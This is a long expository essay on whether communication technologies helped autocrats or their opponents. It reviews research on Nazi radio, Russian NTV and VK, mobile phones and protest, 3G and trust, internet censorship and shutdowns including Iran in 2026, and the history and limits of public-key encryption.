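Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, used these switches to estimate radio's effect on the Nazi vote. They calculated signal strength in each of more than 900 districts at each election from the position and power of each transmitter and the terrain around it. A stronger signal brought more listeners. On average, 18.9% of households paid for a radio subscription in 1930, and the figure was about 2.8 points higher in districts where the signal was one standard deviation stronger.

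Broadcasters had put the transmitters near big cities, where people voted differently anyway, so the study compares districts within the same region. It adjusts for population, distance to the nearest large city, religion, occupations, unemployment and how the district voted in 1924, before most people had radio. It also checks elections that radio should not have affected. Signal strength had no significant relationship with the Nazi vote in 1928, when broadcasts were still apolitical.

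After the news turned political, the Nazi vote grew more slowly where reception was better. For each additional percentage point in the predicted share of households with a radio subscription, the Nazi gain between 1928 and 1930 was 0.217 points smaller. The average district had a predicted share of 18.76%, so without radio the Nazis would have won about 0.217 × 18.76 = 4.1 points more, or 22.3% of the vote in September 1930 instead of 18.2%. The pattern continued through the two elections of 1932. Where reception improved between 1930 and 1932, the Nazi vote fell relative to other districts. This is a stronger test because it compares each district with its own past.

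The effect then reversed, and between November 1932 and March 1933 the Nazi vote rose faster where radio reception was better. By the same method, switching off the radio in January 1933 would have cut the Nazi share in March from 43.9% to 41.0%, a difference of about a quarter of the party's gain between the two elections.

The reversal in radio's effect is the most convincing part of the study. Adena and colleagues repeated the calculation using each district's signal at different dates, including 1928, and still found that radio hurt the Nazis in 1930 and helped them in 1933. If some hidden trait of districts with strong signals, such as richer voters, explained the results, it would have to have worked against the Nazis until January 1933 and then in their favour a few weeks later.

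The 1933 figure is still open to doubt. If pro-Weimar radio news had held down the Nazi vote in some districts, the Nazis had more votes to gain there once that news stopped, so part of the rise may come from the loss of opposing broadcasts rather than from Hitler's own. The Nazis were arresting Communist leaders and suppressing newspapers in the same weeks, and the estimate would be too high if this repression changed more votes where reception was good. Both "no radio" scenarios also go beyond the data, since even the least connected district in 1931 had 4.46 radio subscriptions per 100 households.

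The Nazi vote share rose from 2.6% in 1928 to 37.3% in July 1932, even though the government used radio against the party for most of that time, so it would be wrong to conclude that more radio would have stopped Hitler. It would also be wrong to conclude that radio made him chancellor. The Nazi share had slipped to 33.1% by November, and he took office through a deal among conservative politicians who thought they could constrain him. He gained control of the transmitters by gaining control of the government. The last cabinets before his had made the handover easier in the second half of 1932 by placing the regional broadcasting companies under the Interior Ministry and ordering every station to carry a daily "Government Hour".

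Adena and colleagues also estimate that, if four voters listened to each subscribed set, the government's message in 1930 (do not vote for the extremists) changed the behaviour of 36.8% of its audience, and the Nazi message in 1933 changed that of 9.8%. The Nazis had less time and were aiming at poor workers, who seldom owned a set. It is also easier to talk people out of voting for a party than into it, since they can stay at home. Radio seems to have done more to help the Nazis gain committed supporters. Adena and colleagues attribute 58% of the people who joined the party in the first months of 1933 to the broadcasts, though this figure rests on the same "no radio" scenario and on the 613 districts with membership records.

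### When propaganda backfired

Once Hitler had banned the other parties, elections no longer measured what people thought. For the later 1930s, the study instead measures ordinary Germans' actions against Jews, using antisemitic letters to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer* and deportations of Jews before 1942, many of which began with a neighbour's denunciation. A one-standard-deviation increase in signal strength in 1937 was associated with 21% more deportations from a city and 22% more letters. The averages were small, at 11.7 people deported and 1.76 letters per city. The study found no clear effect on attacks on synagogues during the pogrom of November 1938, perhaps because party officials organised them.

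The averages combine two groups of towns with opposite results. Some German towns with Jewish communities had massacred their Jewish residents during the Black Death, around 1349, and others had not. Earlier research had used these massacres as a marker of long-lasting local antisemitism. In towns with a medieval pogrom, the effect of radio was 2.6 to 3.8 times the average. In towns without one, better reception was associated with 28% fewer deportations and 45% fewer letters.

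Adena and colleagues think that people who knew the propaganda was false drew conclusions about the regime that broadcast it, and may have become more willing to hide Jews. If the broadcasts had only signalled that attacks would go unpunished, they should have encouraged attacks everywhere or had no effect. The fall in attacks in some places suggests that listeners were judging the message.

This is weaker evidence than the election results. By 1937 the comparison is only between different cities, not between a city and its own past, and the pogroms used as a marker of antisemitism were almost six centuries old. The number of deportations also depends on how many Jews had already emigrated, which may have differed between towns for reasons unrelated to radio. Still, propaganda also had stronger effects in places that scored higher on the study's two other measures of susceptibility, the vote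 for an antisemitic party in 1924 and inequality in land ownership. An autocrat with a monopoly on broadcasting could apparently strengthen a prejudice much more easily than create one.

### Cheap sets and distant transmitters

The Nazis tried to spread radio ownership, which suggests that cheap receivers did not favour the people who owned them. Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, ordered the mass production of an affordable set, and the government excused more people from the subscription fee. The share of German households with a radio rose from a third in 1934 to 65% in 1938. For those without one, party "wireless wardens" set up communal receivers and organised group listening.

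Orwell's rule about simple weapons fits radio if it is applied to transmitters rather than receivers. Anyone with a rifle can fire it, but owning a radio set did not let people broadcast. Transmitters stayed expensive, conspicuous and subject to licensing, so by Orwell's test they were in the same class as battleships.

But a ruler cannot license or seize a transmitter in another country. At night, medium-wave signals bounce off a charged layer of the upper atmosphere and come down hundreds of miles away, and short waves can do so by day as well. The Nazis prosecuted people for listening to foreign stations, and the wardens who set up communal radios also reported illegal listeners.

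*War of the Waves* (Gagliarducci et al., 2020) studies the BBC's broadcasts to Italy during the German occupation, which began in September 1943. Sunspots change how well the upper atmosphere reflects radio waves, so BBC reception in Italian towns varied from month to month for reasons that neither the Germans nor the Resistance could influence. Better reception led to substantially more political violence. This seems to be because the broadcasts helped the Resistance coordinate, since they had no lasting effect on how people felt about the regime. The method assumes that sunspots affected the fighting only through the BBC, but armies also used long-distance radio. British troops were also advancing up the peninsula, so Italians could expect help that listeners in most dictatorships could not.

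Governments can also fight a foreign signal by jamming it, which means broadcasting noise on the same frequency. The Soviet Union jammed Western stations, with interruptions, from the late 1940s until the late 1980s. A local jammer covers only a limited area, so the authorities concentrated on cities, and listeners could often hear more in the countryside. After the Second World War, many Soviet homes had no radio. They had a loudspeaker wired to a local relay station, which played only what the station sent, so the state had no need to jam it. Jamming took constant effort, unlike cutting off a network the state already controls, as governments later did with internet shutdowns.

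Independent transmitters inside a country can matter just as much while they last. Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya, three of the five economists behind the German study, examined Russia's 1999 parliamentary election in *Media and Political Persuasion* (2011). NTV was then the only national television channel independent of the government, and about three-quarters of Russians could receive it. Much of its network came from a Soviet educational channel, so planners had not placed the transmitters with elections in mind. After adjusting for other differences between places, the 2011 study found that access to NTV cut the vote for the government's party by 8.9 percentage points, raised the combined vote for the main opposition parties by 6.3 points and lowered turnout by 3.8 points. Adena and colleagues put the persuasion rate of NTV's message against the government party at 65%, well above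 their figures for either German campaign.

NTV was independent of the government but not neutral, because its owner, the businessman Vladimir Gusinsky, backed a rival party. Still, Russian voters could hear a second version of the news, and many acted on it. In April 2001 the state-controlled gas company Gazprom took over the channel. Within a few years, the same channel was showing news loyal to the Kremlin on the same television sets.

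## Did the internet and mobile phones help protesters more than rulers?

When Gazprom took over NTV, Russians lost a second version of the news, which only a large company could have broadcast. The internet seemed to remove this dependence on large companies, because anyone with a connection could publish. In 2010 the Stanford political scientist Larry Diamond popularised the phrase "liberation technology" for digital tools that let citizens voice opinions, organise protests and widen their freedoms. Within a year, protesters who had organised partly through Facebook had helped to bring down the rulers of Tunisia and Egypt. Diamond was more careful than many who borrowed his phrase, and wrote that autocrats were learning to master the same tools and that the outcome would also depend on political organisation and strategy.

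Doubters had made their case seven years earlier. In *Dot Com for Dictators*, Kalathil (2003), a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, pointed out that much of what autocratic governments did online had little to do with dissidents. Singaporeans could file notice of a marriage on a government website. Chinese ministries were starting to buy supplies through online auctions, which cut out corrupt middlemen. Services like these made governments work better and probably more popular. China had also filled its domestic internet with news, sport and weather in Chinese, so most users had little reason to look for anything the government blocked. Kalathil still hoped for reform, but expected it to come more from officials than from hackers.

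### Did phones and social networks bring people onto the streets?

Between 1998 and 2012 mobile phones spread across Africa, often to places that had never had landlines. *Liberation Technology* (Manacorda and Tesei, 2020) compares phone coverage with protests in small areas across the continent. Operators probably went first to towns, where people protest more anyway, so the paper uses lightning as an instrumental variable. Storms damage phone masts, so coverage spread more slowly where lightning was frequent.

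Phones increased protest only when the economy was doing badly. According to the economists' summary in Microeconomic Insights, when growth fell by about four percentage points, protests per head rose by 8% to 23% more in areas with full mobile coverage than in areas with none, depending on the source of protest data. The effect was larger in undemocratic countries and where the state had captured the traditional media.

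Lightning could affect protest in other ways, such as by cutting off electricity, but it had no relationship with protest in the years before phones arrived, which makes this less of a concern. A bigger worry is that the protest counts come largely from software that scans news reports, and journalists are more likely to hear about a protest in a town with phones. Surveys that asked Africans whether they had protested gave similar results, so better reporting probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

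These were basic phones for calls and texts. The best evidence on social media comes from Russia, where people in many cities protested in December 2011 against fraud in a parliamentary election. In *Social Media and Protest Participation*, Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2020) studied the role in the protests of VK, Russia's most popular social network. Pavel Durov launched VK in 2006, the year he graduated from Saint Petersburg State University. He invited students through a university forum and approved each account himself. The students' friends and relatives back home tended to join next, so cities that happened to send more students to the university in Durov's years got a head start on VK.

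Enikolopov and colleagues used this accident as an instrument for VK use in 625 cities, adjusting for how many students each city had sent a few years earlier and later. They found that 10% more VK users raised the chance of a protest by 4.6 percentage points and the number of protesters by 19%. VK use in 2011 did not predict where people had protested before VK existed, which suggests that VK had not simply caught on in rebellious cities.

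Three years later the same economists published a correction, the *Online Corrigendum to “Social Media and Protest Participation”* (2023). They had used the wrong coordinates for 58 cities, which distorted two control variables, the distances to Moscow and Saint Petersburg. With the correct coordinates, the instrument barely predicted VK use. The usual measure of its strength fell from 10.97 to about 0.7, and economists generally want at least 10.

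Enikolopov and colleagues blame the two distances, which are so similar (a correlation of 0.98) that a regression can hardly separate their effects. If they keep only the distance to Saint Petersburg, or use driving distances, the instrument works again and the results are much the same as before. The explanation is reasonable, but a fix chosen after the original method failed is less convincing than one chosen in advance. Cities that had sent more students in Durov's years still had more protests after the correction, so the doubt is mainly about the size of VK's effect. In a plain comparison without the instrument, 10% more users goes with only about a 0.7-point higher chance of a protest. The 4.6-point estimate is probably best treated as the high end.

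VK seems to have helped people who were already angry find each other, but it did not turn people against the government. Where it was more popular, pro-government candidates and parties won larger shares of the vote in 2008, 2011 and 2012, and in a survey a few weeks before the protests, people there were less likely to say they would join one. Cities whose users were split between VK and Facebook had fewer protests, although users of both networks discussed the fraud. The split made it harder to agree on a time and place, but it would have mattered little if people had only needed news of the fraud.

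The government then did to VK roughly what it had done to NTV. In 2014 Durov left the company and the country, saying he had refused to give the security service data on the organisers of protests in Ukraine. VK passed to owners close to the Kremlin.

Fergusson and Molina (2019), in *Facebook Causes Protests*, found a similar pattern in many countries. When Facebook added a new language, protests increased in the countries where people speak it. But Facebook chose which languages to add, and may have favoured places where interest in politics was already growing.

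### Faster phones and trust in government

Third-generation (3G) networks were the first that let people browse the web and watch videos freely on their phones. In *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya (2020) matched the spread of 3G to Gallup surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries between 2008 and 2017. They compared regions of the same country that got 3G at different times, and checked the result using lightning as an instrumental variable. Over the decade, 3G reached an additional 39% of the average region's population, which reduced the share of people with confidence in the national government by 2.5 percentage points, from an average of 51%. In their summary for FREE Policy Briefs (2021), they equate this drop with the effect of a 2.2-point rise in unemployment. By proportion, a region that went from no coverage to full coverage would lose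 about 6.4 points.

Confidence did not fall everywhere. In countries that censored the internet, 3G brought more people online but had no effect on their opinion of the government. Confidence fell more than average where the government controlled newspapers and television but left the internet free. It rose in the least corrupt countries, such as Denmark. Guriev and colleagues conclude that people were learning how they were governed, and show that corruption scandals made people perceive more corruption in places with 3G than elsewhere.

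This is strong evidence that an autocrat has reason to fear an open internet, but weaker evidence that censorship works. Gallup did about 80% of the interviews face to face, and people in a country that censors websites may not tell a stranger what they think of the president, so the survey could easily have missed any anger that 3G caused. Governments that censor also differ in many other ways from those that don't.

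### What rulers gained

Rød and Weidmann found a modest link between press censorship and the growth of the internet in autocracies. In their data for 1993 to 2010, ten more points on a 100-point scale of press censorship predicted that about 0.3 percentage points more of the population would be online a year later, when the average was around 5%. They also tested whether the internet made autocracies more democratic and found no effect in either direction.

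They also sorted autocracies by internet use in the last five years of their data. In the less connected half, nine countries moved towards democracy and none moved away. In the more connected half, five moved towards democracy and six away. This is weak evidence that the internet hindered democracy, because the less connected countries were poorer and different in many other respects, and the scores are crude. Sudan, for example, counts as moving towards democracy in 2010, but Omar al-Bashir, who had ruled since a coup in 1989, stayed in power until 2019.

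The political scientist Xu Xu studied how rulers can use digital surveillance. A ruler who doesn't know who is angry has to buy off everyone, for example with better schools and clinics. If surveillance identifies the few people likely to organise a revolt, he can arrest them and spend less on the rest. Xu compared Chinese counties before and after they introduced digital surveillance systems, and found that county governments then spent more on public security, arrested more activists and provided fewer public goods. *How Authoritarianism Transforms* (Schlumberger, Edel and colleagues, 2023) summarises the result as more targeted repression, which makes it cheaper to keep everyone else content. The comparison would be misleading if the police installed the systems first where they expected trouble.

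In *Digital Repression in Autocracies*, Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2020) studied whether digital repression affects the survival of governments. They built an index from expert ratings of how much each dictatorship monitored, censored and shut down the internet and social media. When a dictatorship's score rose by one unit, a little more than a standard deviation, its chance of facing any protest in the following year fell by 4 to 6 percentage points, from a baseline of 58%. Torture and political killings rose along with digital repression, so dictators were not using it as a substitute for violence.

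The evidence on survival is weaker. Dictatorships that scored one unit higher on digital repression were about 1.3 percentage points less likely to fall in a given year, when the average risk was 3.7%. But when Frantz and colleagues followed the same dictatorship over time, more digital repression made no detectable difference to its chance of falling. The difference between dictatorships was also not statistically significant in two standard alternative models. The data included only 41 falls, and Frantz and colleagues state that they cannot establish whether the relationship is causal.

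Even the finding on protest could be misleading, since governments that step up censorship usually do other things at the same time. Frantz and colleagues give the example of Cambodia, where the government temporarily blocked Facebook in 2013 and set up a "Cyber War Team" to monitor the internet. Protests fell from 36 in 2014 to one in 2017. But the government had also used brute force against protesters, which could have reduced protests without any censorship.

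### How a government filters, floods and shuts down a network

When someone tries to open a foreign news site that the government has banned, the phone first requests the site's numerical address from a directory server, usually run by the internet provider. The provider can return a false address. If the user gets the right one from somewhere else, equipment at the provider or the border can discard everything sent to it. Banned and permitted sites sometimes share an address, so the equipment can also read the site's name, which the phone normally sends unencrypted as the connection starts, and break the connection if the site is banned.

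A virtual private network (VPN) gets around all of these steps by sending traffic through an encrypted link to a computer abroad. Censors therefore look for traffic that resembles a VPN's and block it too. The government also orders domestic companies to delete posts and hand over user data. Rød and Weidmann add that even a "blocked" page is useful to censors, because readers who see it learn that the government is watching.

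Internet filters don't need to be perfect to work, because most people don't try to get round them. In an experiment with about 1,800 participants, the economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave university students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet for 18 months. Nearly half of the students offered access never used it, and almost none of the rest spent time on blocked foreign news sites. Chen and Yang then gave some students quizzes with small prizes, which they could answer only by reading foreign news. These students kept reading it after the prizes stopped, and became more critical of the government. They told their roommates little of what they learned.

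The experiment gives unusually clear evidence of the effect of access because students were given it at random. Students at leading Beijing universities may be more content than most Chinese people, and Chen and Yang measured opinions and intentions, not protests. Still, their results fit those for 3G. Censorship may last because people don't know what they are missing, so removing the filter does little until they have a reason to look.

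Flooding affects people who are already looking for information. When a damaging story appears, officials, paid commenters and automated accounts post in large numbers on the same platform. Some praise the government or change the subject, and others offer conflicting versions of what happened. Nobody has to delete the original story, because readers can no longer find it easily or tell whether to believe it. Frantz and colleagues consider Russia's government especially good at this.

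A shutdown is much cruder. A government can order mobile companies to switch off data in one district for a few hours, as Russia did during protests in Moscow in 2019. If that is not enough, it can order every provider to stop exchanging traffic with foreign networks. This takes little skill, and countries with few international connections can do it quickly. Frantz and colleagues note that Eritrea and Tajikistan repress more online than their technical ability would suggest, probably because cutting the connection is easy.

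But a shutdown also stops businesses from trading and deprives the police of information. Frantz and colleagues cite Anita Gohdes's research on Syria's civil war, which found that the government targeted its opponents more precisely where it could monitor the internet and used more indiscriminate violence where it could not. A government can reduce the economic cost of a shutdown by building a domestic network that keeps banks and official websites running while the country is cut off from the global internet. An Iranian official announced such a project in 2011, and the government used a nationwide shutdown against protests in November 2019.

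### Iran in January 2026

On 28 December 2025 shopkeepers in Tehran closed their shops over the collapse of Iran's currency. Protests spread across the country within days, and many of the protesters demanded the end of the Islamic Republic. This was an economic crisis in an undemocratic country with state-controlled media, the conditions in which Manacorda and Tesei had found that phones matter. Reza Pahlavi, the exiled son of the last shah, called for protests on the evenings of 8 and 9 January, and very large crowds came.

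On the evening of 8 January, Iran's government cut internet access, and traffic fell to around 1% of its normal level, according to the monitoring group NetBlocks. The authorities also blocked text messages and many phone calls. Some calls and approved domestic websites came back within days, but most Iranians had no normal access to the foreign internet for weeks.

Starlink, a satellite internet service run by the American company SpaceX, was new since 2019. Its dishes connect directly to satellites, so they don't depend on Iranian providers. Smugglers had brought tens of thousands of dishes into Iran, where they were illegal, and SpaceX reportedly waived its fees during the blackout. The government searched homes for dishes and jammed the signals, which made the service slow or useless in some areas. Enough dishes still worked for Iranians to send out videos, including footage of rows of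 bodies at a morgue complex in Kahrizak, south of Tehran.

Starlink could not replace the network that the government had switched off. If there were 50,000 dishes and 20 people shared each one, about a million people had some access, in a country of roughly 90 million. People used the dishes to send evidence abroad, but a crowd in a provincial town could not use them to find out which streets were safe. Encrypted messaging apps did not help either when phones had no connection.

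Security forces shot into the crowds on 8 and 9 January. The government later put the number of dead at 3,117. The Human Rights Activists News Agency, a US-based group, has confirmed about 7,000 deaths, and some estimates are several times higher. The police arrested tens of thousands of people, reportedly using street cameras to identify some of them. By mid-January most of the protests had stopped, and there had been no large-scale defections from the security forces.

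It's hard to say how much the blackout contributed, because the shooting began within hours of it. The blackout may have kept people at home by cutting them off from friends who were already out. It also hid the scale of the killing for several days, which may have made the killing easier to order.

Egypt's government had also cut off nearly all of the country's internet for five days in January 2011. The crowds in Cairo grew anyway, perhaps partly because people who could no longer follow events from home went out to see for themselves. The army announced that it would not use force against the protesters, and Hosni Mubarak resigned on 11 February. Two cases can't prove a rule, but of these two governments, only the one whose soldiers kept shooting survived the protests.

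### Why more protest has not meant many more falls

The studies of phones and VK measure protests, which rarely topple a dictatorship. Frantz and colleagues count 41 dictatorships that fell between 2001 and 2017, about 3.8% a year, which implies some 1,080 years of dictatorship, counting each country separately. Protests took place in 58% of those years, or about 625. They brought down 23% of the dictatorships that fell, which is nine or ten. By this rough estimate, protesters toppled the government in about one of every 65 to 70 years with protests.

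If phones increased protest in every dictatorship by 23%, the top of Manacorda and Tesei's range, and the chance of falling to protest rose in proportion, that chance would go from about 0.9% to 1.1% a year. This would be a small check on autocrats, and a modest improvement in surveillance or policing could cancel it.

The danger to rulers may not grow in proportion to the number of protests. Frantz and colleagues suggest that social media have made protests easier to start but less likely to succeed, because organisers no longer need to build the broad organisations that used to sustain a movement. In Dragu and Lupu's formula, $(1 - S) \times G$, if phones lower the government's chance of stopping a movement from forming ($S$) from 50% to 40%, but thinner organisation lowers the movement's chance of winning ($G$) from 20% to 15%, the chance that the government falls drops from 10% to 9%,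 even though protests are more common.

Rulers who use surveillance can still lose. In January 2014, people near the protests in Kyiv received a text message that read "Dear subscriber, you are registered as a participant in a mass disturbance". Ukraine's president, Viktor Yanukovych, fled a month later, after the police had killed dozens of protesters and then withdrawn from the city centre.

In Malaysia the internet helped weaken a ruling coalition through elections, without a revolt. Guriev and colleagues cite a study by Luke Miner, which found that high-speed internet contributed to ending the coalition's 40-year monopoly on power. In 2008 the coalition lost the two-thirds majority in parliament that had let it change the constitution at will, and in 2018 it lost office. Malaysia's elections were not fair, but the opposition could win them. The government had also promised foreign technology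 companies that it would not censor the internet, a policy Kalathil described in 2003 as a way to attract investors.

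## Did public-key cryptography put citizens beyond the state's reach?

A telegraph clerk in Konya could read every message he relayed, and a century later the companies that ran mobile networks and VK could do the same. Encryption prevents this by scrambling a message so that only someone with the right key, in effect a secret number, can read it. Governments and armies had used it for centuries, but it was of little use to strangers, because the sender and receiver had to share the key beforehand. An embassy could send its codebook by courier, but two people planning a protest could not safely share a key over the phone, because anyone tapping the line would have it too.

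Public-key cryptography, developed in the 1970s, lets two people agree on a secret even if an eavesdropper hears everything that passes between them.

### How two strangers agree on a secret

The method that Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published in 1976 needs only multiplication and remainders. Suppose Anna and Boris agree, on an open line, to use the prime number 23 and the base 5. Anna then picks 6 and Boris picks 15, and each keeps the number secret, even from the other.

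Anna raises 5 to the power of her secret number, divides by 23 and sends Boris only the remainder. Since $5^6 = 15{,}625 = 679 \times 23 + 8$, she sends 8. Boris does the same with $5^{15}$ and sends 19.

Each then raises the number they received to the power of their own secret. Anna works out $19^6$, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 23. Boris works out $8^{15}$, which also leaves 2. The answers match because both have computed 5 to the power of 6 × 15, in a different order, and dropping multiples of 23 along the way doesn't change the remainder. They now share the secret 2 without ever having sent it, and their phones can use it as the key for scrambling messages.

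An eavesdropper has heard 23, 5, 8 and 19. To get the secret, she has to find which power of 5 leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 23. With numbers this small she can try each power in turn. The remainders run 5, 2, 10, 4, 20, 8, so she succeeds on the sixth attempt. But they jump about, so a remainder close to 8 doesn't tell her that she is close to the right power. Real systems of this kind use primes of about 900 digits. Anna can still compute her remainder in a fraction of a second, because she can square repeatedly to get from $5^2$ to $5^4$ to $5^8$, skipping the powers in between, but the eavesdropper has no comparable shortcut.

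Most phones now run the same exchange on points of an elliptic curve instead of on ordinary numbers, which allows much shorter keys, typically 256 bits. The best publicly known attack on a good 256-bit curve takes about $2^{128}$ steps, or roughly ten billion billion years on a machine doing a trillion steps a second. But nobody has proved that a much faster method doesn't exist, so confidence in the security rests on many clever people having looked for one and failed.

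Another weakness of the exchange is that Anna can't tell whether the 19 came from Boris. Police who control the line could agree one secret with Anna and another with Boris, then read each message before passing it on. Websites deal with this by presenting a certificate, in which a company the browser trusts vouches for the site's key. In July 2019 Kazakhstan's government told citizens to install a government certificate, which would have let it impersonate any website. Google, Mozilla and Apple made their browsers reject the certificate the following month.

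Ordinary internet encryption protects a message only between the phone and a company's server, where the company can read it and the police can ask for it. With end-to-end encryption, the two phones run the key exchange with each other, so the company passes on scrambled text and has no readable copy to hand over. WhatsApp finished turning this on for all of its more than one billion users in April 2016.

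### How the method left government hands

A government discovered public-key cryptography first. In 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, showed that it was possible in principle. His colleagues Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson worked out practical versions in 1973 and 1974. GCHQ kept the work secret until December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died. The secrecy had long been pointless by then, because Diffie and Hellman, at Stanford, had independently found Williamson's method and published it in an engineering journal, and three researchers at MIT had announced RSA, essentially Cocks's method, in 1977.

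The National Security Agency (NSA), GCHQ's American counterpart, was uneasy from the start. In 1977 one of its employees warned the engineers' professional association in a letter that publishing such research might break the arms export laws, but the researchers published anyway.

In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer and anti-nuclear campaigner, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email. He was reacting to a Senate bill that urged communications companies to ensure the government could read their customers' messages. Friends put PGP on the internet, and it quickly spread abroad. American law classed strong encryption as a munition, so customs officials opened a criminal investigation, but prosecutors dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. Zimmermann liked to quote a message from a Latvian user, who wrote during Russia's constitutional crisis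 of 1993 that PGP would help democrats in Russia if a dictatorship returned.

The Clinton administration tried to offer strong encryption that police could still decrypt. In April 1993 it announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls. At the start of each call, the chip transmitted that call's key, locked with a second key unique to the chip. As a safeguard, two government agencies would each hold half of the chip's key, and police with legal authority could collect both halves and listen. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that a user could make the chip accept a bogus version of the locked key. The chip tested it only with a 16-bit checksum, so one random attempt in 65,536 would pass. A user could therefore encrypt calls with the government's own cipher and prevent police from listening. Few people outside the government bought Clipper phones, and foreigners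 had reason to avoid a phone that the US government could tap.

Meanwhile, the export rules limited most mass-market software sold abroad to 40-bit keys, which allow about 1.1 trillion possibilities. In August 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, tried enough of them to read a message encrypted with the export version of the Netscape browser. The search took eight days on about 120 otherwise idle computers.

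Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. The State Department told him he would need an arms export licence, so he sued in 1995. A federal judge ruled that source code is speech, which the US constitution protects, and in May 1999 an appeals court agreed by two votes to one. The court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, but the government loosened the export rules before it could. The government had announced the change in September 1999, and from January 2000 companies could sell strong encryption in nearly every country after a one-time review. Bernstein's victory therefore never became binding law, though the prospect of losing in court surely made the government more willing to loosen the rules.

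### Why control failed, and what it delayed

The mathematics of public-key cryptography fits on a page and was already in libraries, so officials had to defend distinctions that made little sense. In 1994 the State Department allowed the export of Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography* but not of a floppy disk containing the same code. Supporters of the encryption program PGP took advantage of this distinction by printing its source code as books, which were legal to export, and volunteers in Europe scanned more than 6,000 pages to rebuild the program.

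Business pressure probably mattered more than the protests. Companies couldn't sell things online if thieves could read card numbers, and American software firms didn't want to lose customers to foreign rivals. A George Washington University survey in 1999 counted 805 encryption products made in 35 other countries, none of which a US licence requirement could stop.

The export controls still had an effect. Most people use whatever encryption their software comes with, and for years it came with little or none. PGP didn't solve this because it was hard to use. In a 1999 experiment, Alma Whitten and Doug Tygar asked 12 people to send a signed and encrypted email with it. Only four managed it within 90 minutes, and three sent the secret message unencrypted by mistake. An activist in Minsk could download strong encryption in 1995, but most of the people they needed to write to did not have it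 until messaging apps provided it automatically some twenty years later. The weak export ciphers also outlasted the policy. In 2015, researchers found that many websites, including some belonging to American government agencies, still accepted them, so attackers could force a connection to use a breakable key.

### What encrypted messengers did for protesters

The usual examples of encrypted apps helping people defy a government are Iran in 2017 and 2018, Hong Kong in 2019 and Belarus in 2020. They are weak evidence about encryption because the main app in all three was Telegram, where only the optional one-to-one "secret chats" are end-to-end encrypted. Telegram's servers store messages from groups and broadcast channels in a form the company can read. The police could not get these messages from Telegram because it was abroad and refused to cooperate.

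Telegram later softened its refusal. French police arrested Durov in August 2024 as part of an investigation into crimes on the app, and a month later Telegram said it would give authorities the phone numbers and internet addresses of suspects in response to valid legal requests.

In Hong Kong, protesters against a bill allowing extradition to mainland China used Telegram groups with tens of thousands of members, and sometimes held polls to decide where to go next. In June 2019 police arrested the administrator of one such group, who was at home, not at a protest. The government withdrew the bill that autumn. Beijing then imposed a national security law in June 2020, and many of the movement's organisations disbanded. By then police had arrested thousands of people, and the total later passed 10,000.

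Belarus's president, Alexander Lukashenko, claimed 80% of the vote in August 2020, and the government largely cut off the internet for about three days. Telegram worked intermittently when most other services did not. NEXTA, a Telegram channel run from Warsaw, reached around two million subscribers in a country of 9.4 million and announced times and places for marches. Crowds of 100,000 or more gathered in Minsk, but the security forces stayed loyal and Russia backed Lukashenko, who kept power. The authorities declared NEXTA extremist, and police searched phones for signs that their owners followed it. In May 2021 Belarus diverted a passenger plane to Minsk and arrested one of the passengers, Raman Pratasevich, a former editor of the channel.

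About 40 million Iranians, half the population, were using Telegram when protests broke out in December 2017. Telegram closed an opposition channel that had called for petrol bomb attacks on the police, and Iran blocked the whole app in 2018. Many Iranians found ways to keep using it. Ruhollah Zam ran the closed channel from France. Iranian agents captured him in 2019, and the government executed him in 2020.

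The channels clearly helped people gather, much as VK had in Russia. But encryption had little to do with it, because a broadcast to two million people isn't secret. Encryption matters more for small groups who plan a strike, hide a fugitive or leak a document, and their successes rarely become public. No study like the VK one compares cities with and without encryption, and there is no obvious way to do one, since everyone with a smartphone can get the same app.

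### What encryption leaves exposed

A phone company that can't read its customers' messages still knows where each phone is. Depending on the app, the phone company or the app's owner may also see who contacts whom, when and how often. Such records are called metadata, and Michael Hayden, a former head of the NSA, said in 2014, "We kill people based on metadata." Apps differ in how much metadata they keep. When an American grand jury demanded a user's data from Signal in 2016, the company could supply only the date the account was created and the date it last connected.

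A made-up example shows why call records matter. Suppose the police in a country of ten million spend $1 million a year reading unencrypted messages at the phone companies. Everyone then switches to end-to-end encryption, so the police have to get into phones one at a time, at $2,000 each, and the same budget covers only 500 people. The police will learn almost nothing if they pick those people at random, but they may learn nearly as much as before if call records reveal which 500 people hold the opposition together. Encryption therefore checks the police by ending cheap mass reading, but they can recover much of the loss if they know whom to target.

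The phone itself holds everything in readable form. Hong Kong's government told legislators that between June and November 2019 police had examined the contents of 3,721 phones belonging to arrested people. During protests against Covid lockdowns in China in November 2022, police in Beijing and Shanghai stopped passers-by and checked their phones for foreign apps, so merely having Telegram installed became a risk. British law lets courts jail people who refuse to unlock a device when properly ordered to. Governments also bought spyware that got into phones without police seizing them.

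Informers are the oldest way around encryption. Hong Kong's police admitted in August 2019 that officers had dressed as protesters, and an officer who can pass as a protester in the street can also join a group chat. An infiltrator does not need much skill. In March 2025 America's national security adviser accidentally added a journalist to a Signal group where senior officials were discussing air strikes on Yemen, and the journalist could read the messages even though the encryption worked perfectly.

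### Blocking the apps and pressing the companies

China has largely kept end-to-end encryption from spreading. It blocked WhatsApp in 2017 and Signal in 2021, and in 2024 Apple removed both from its Chinese app store on the government's orders. More than a billion people use WeChat, whose messages pass through Tencent's servers in readable form. A 2015 counter-terrorism law requires companies to help the authorities with decryption. The government kept out tools that would help opponents organise and promoted one it could monitor, which is close to what Dragu and Lupu's model predicts.

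Russia's government was slower and at first incompetent. In 2017 the security service, the FSB, ordered Telegram to hand over the means to decrypt some users' messages, and Telegram refused. The state regulator tried to block the app in April 2018. Telegram kept moving to new addresses on servers rented from Amazon and Google, and the regulator blocked millions of addresses in response, disrupting shops and banks that used the same servers. Telegram's Russian audience grew, and the regulator gave up in June 2020.

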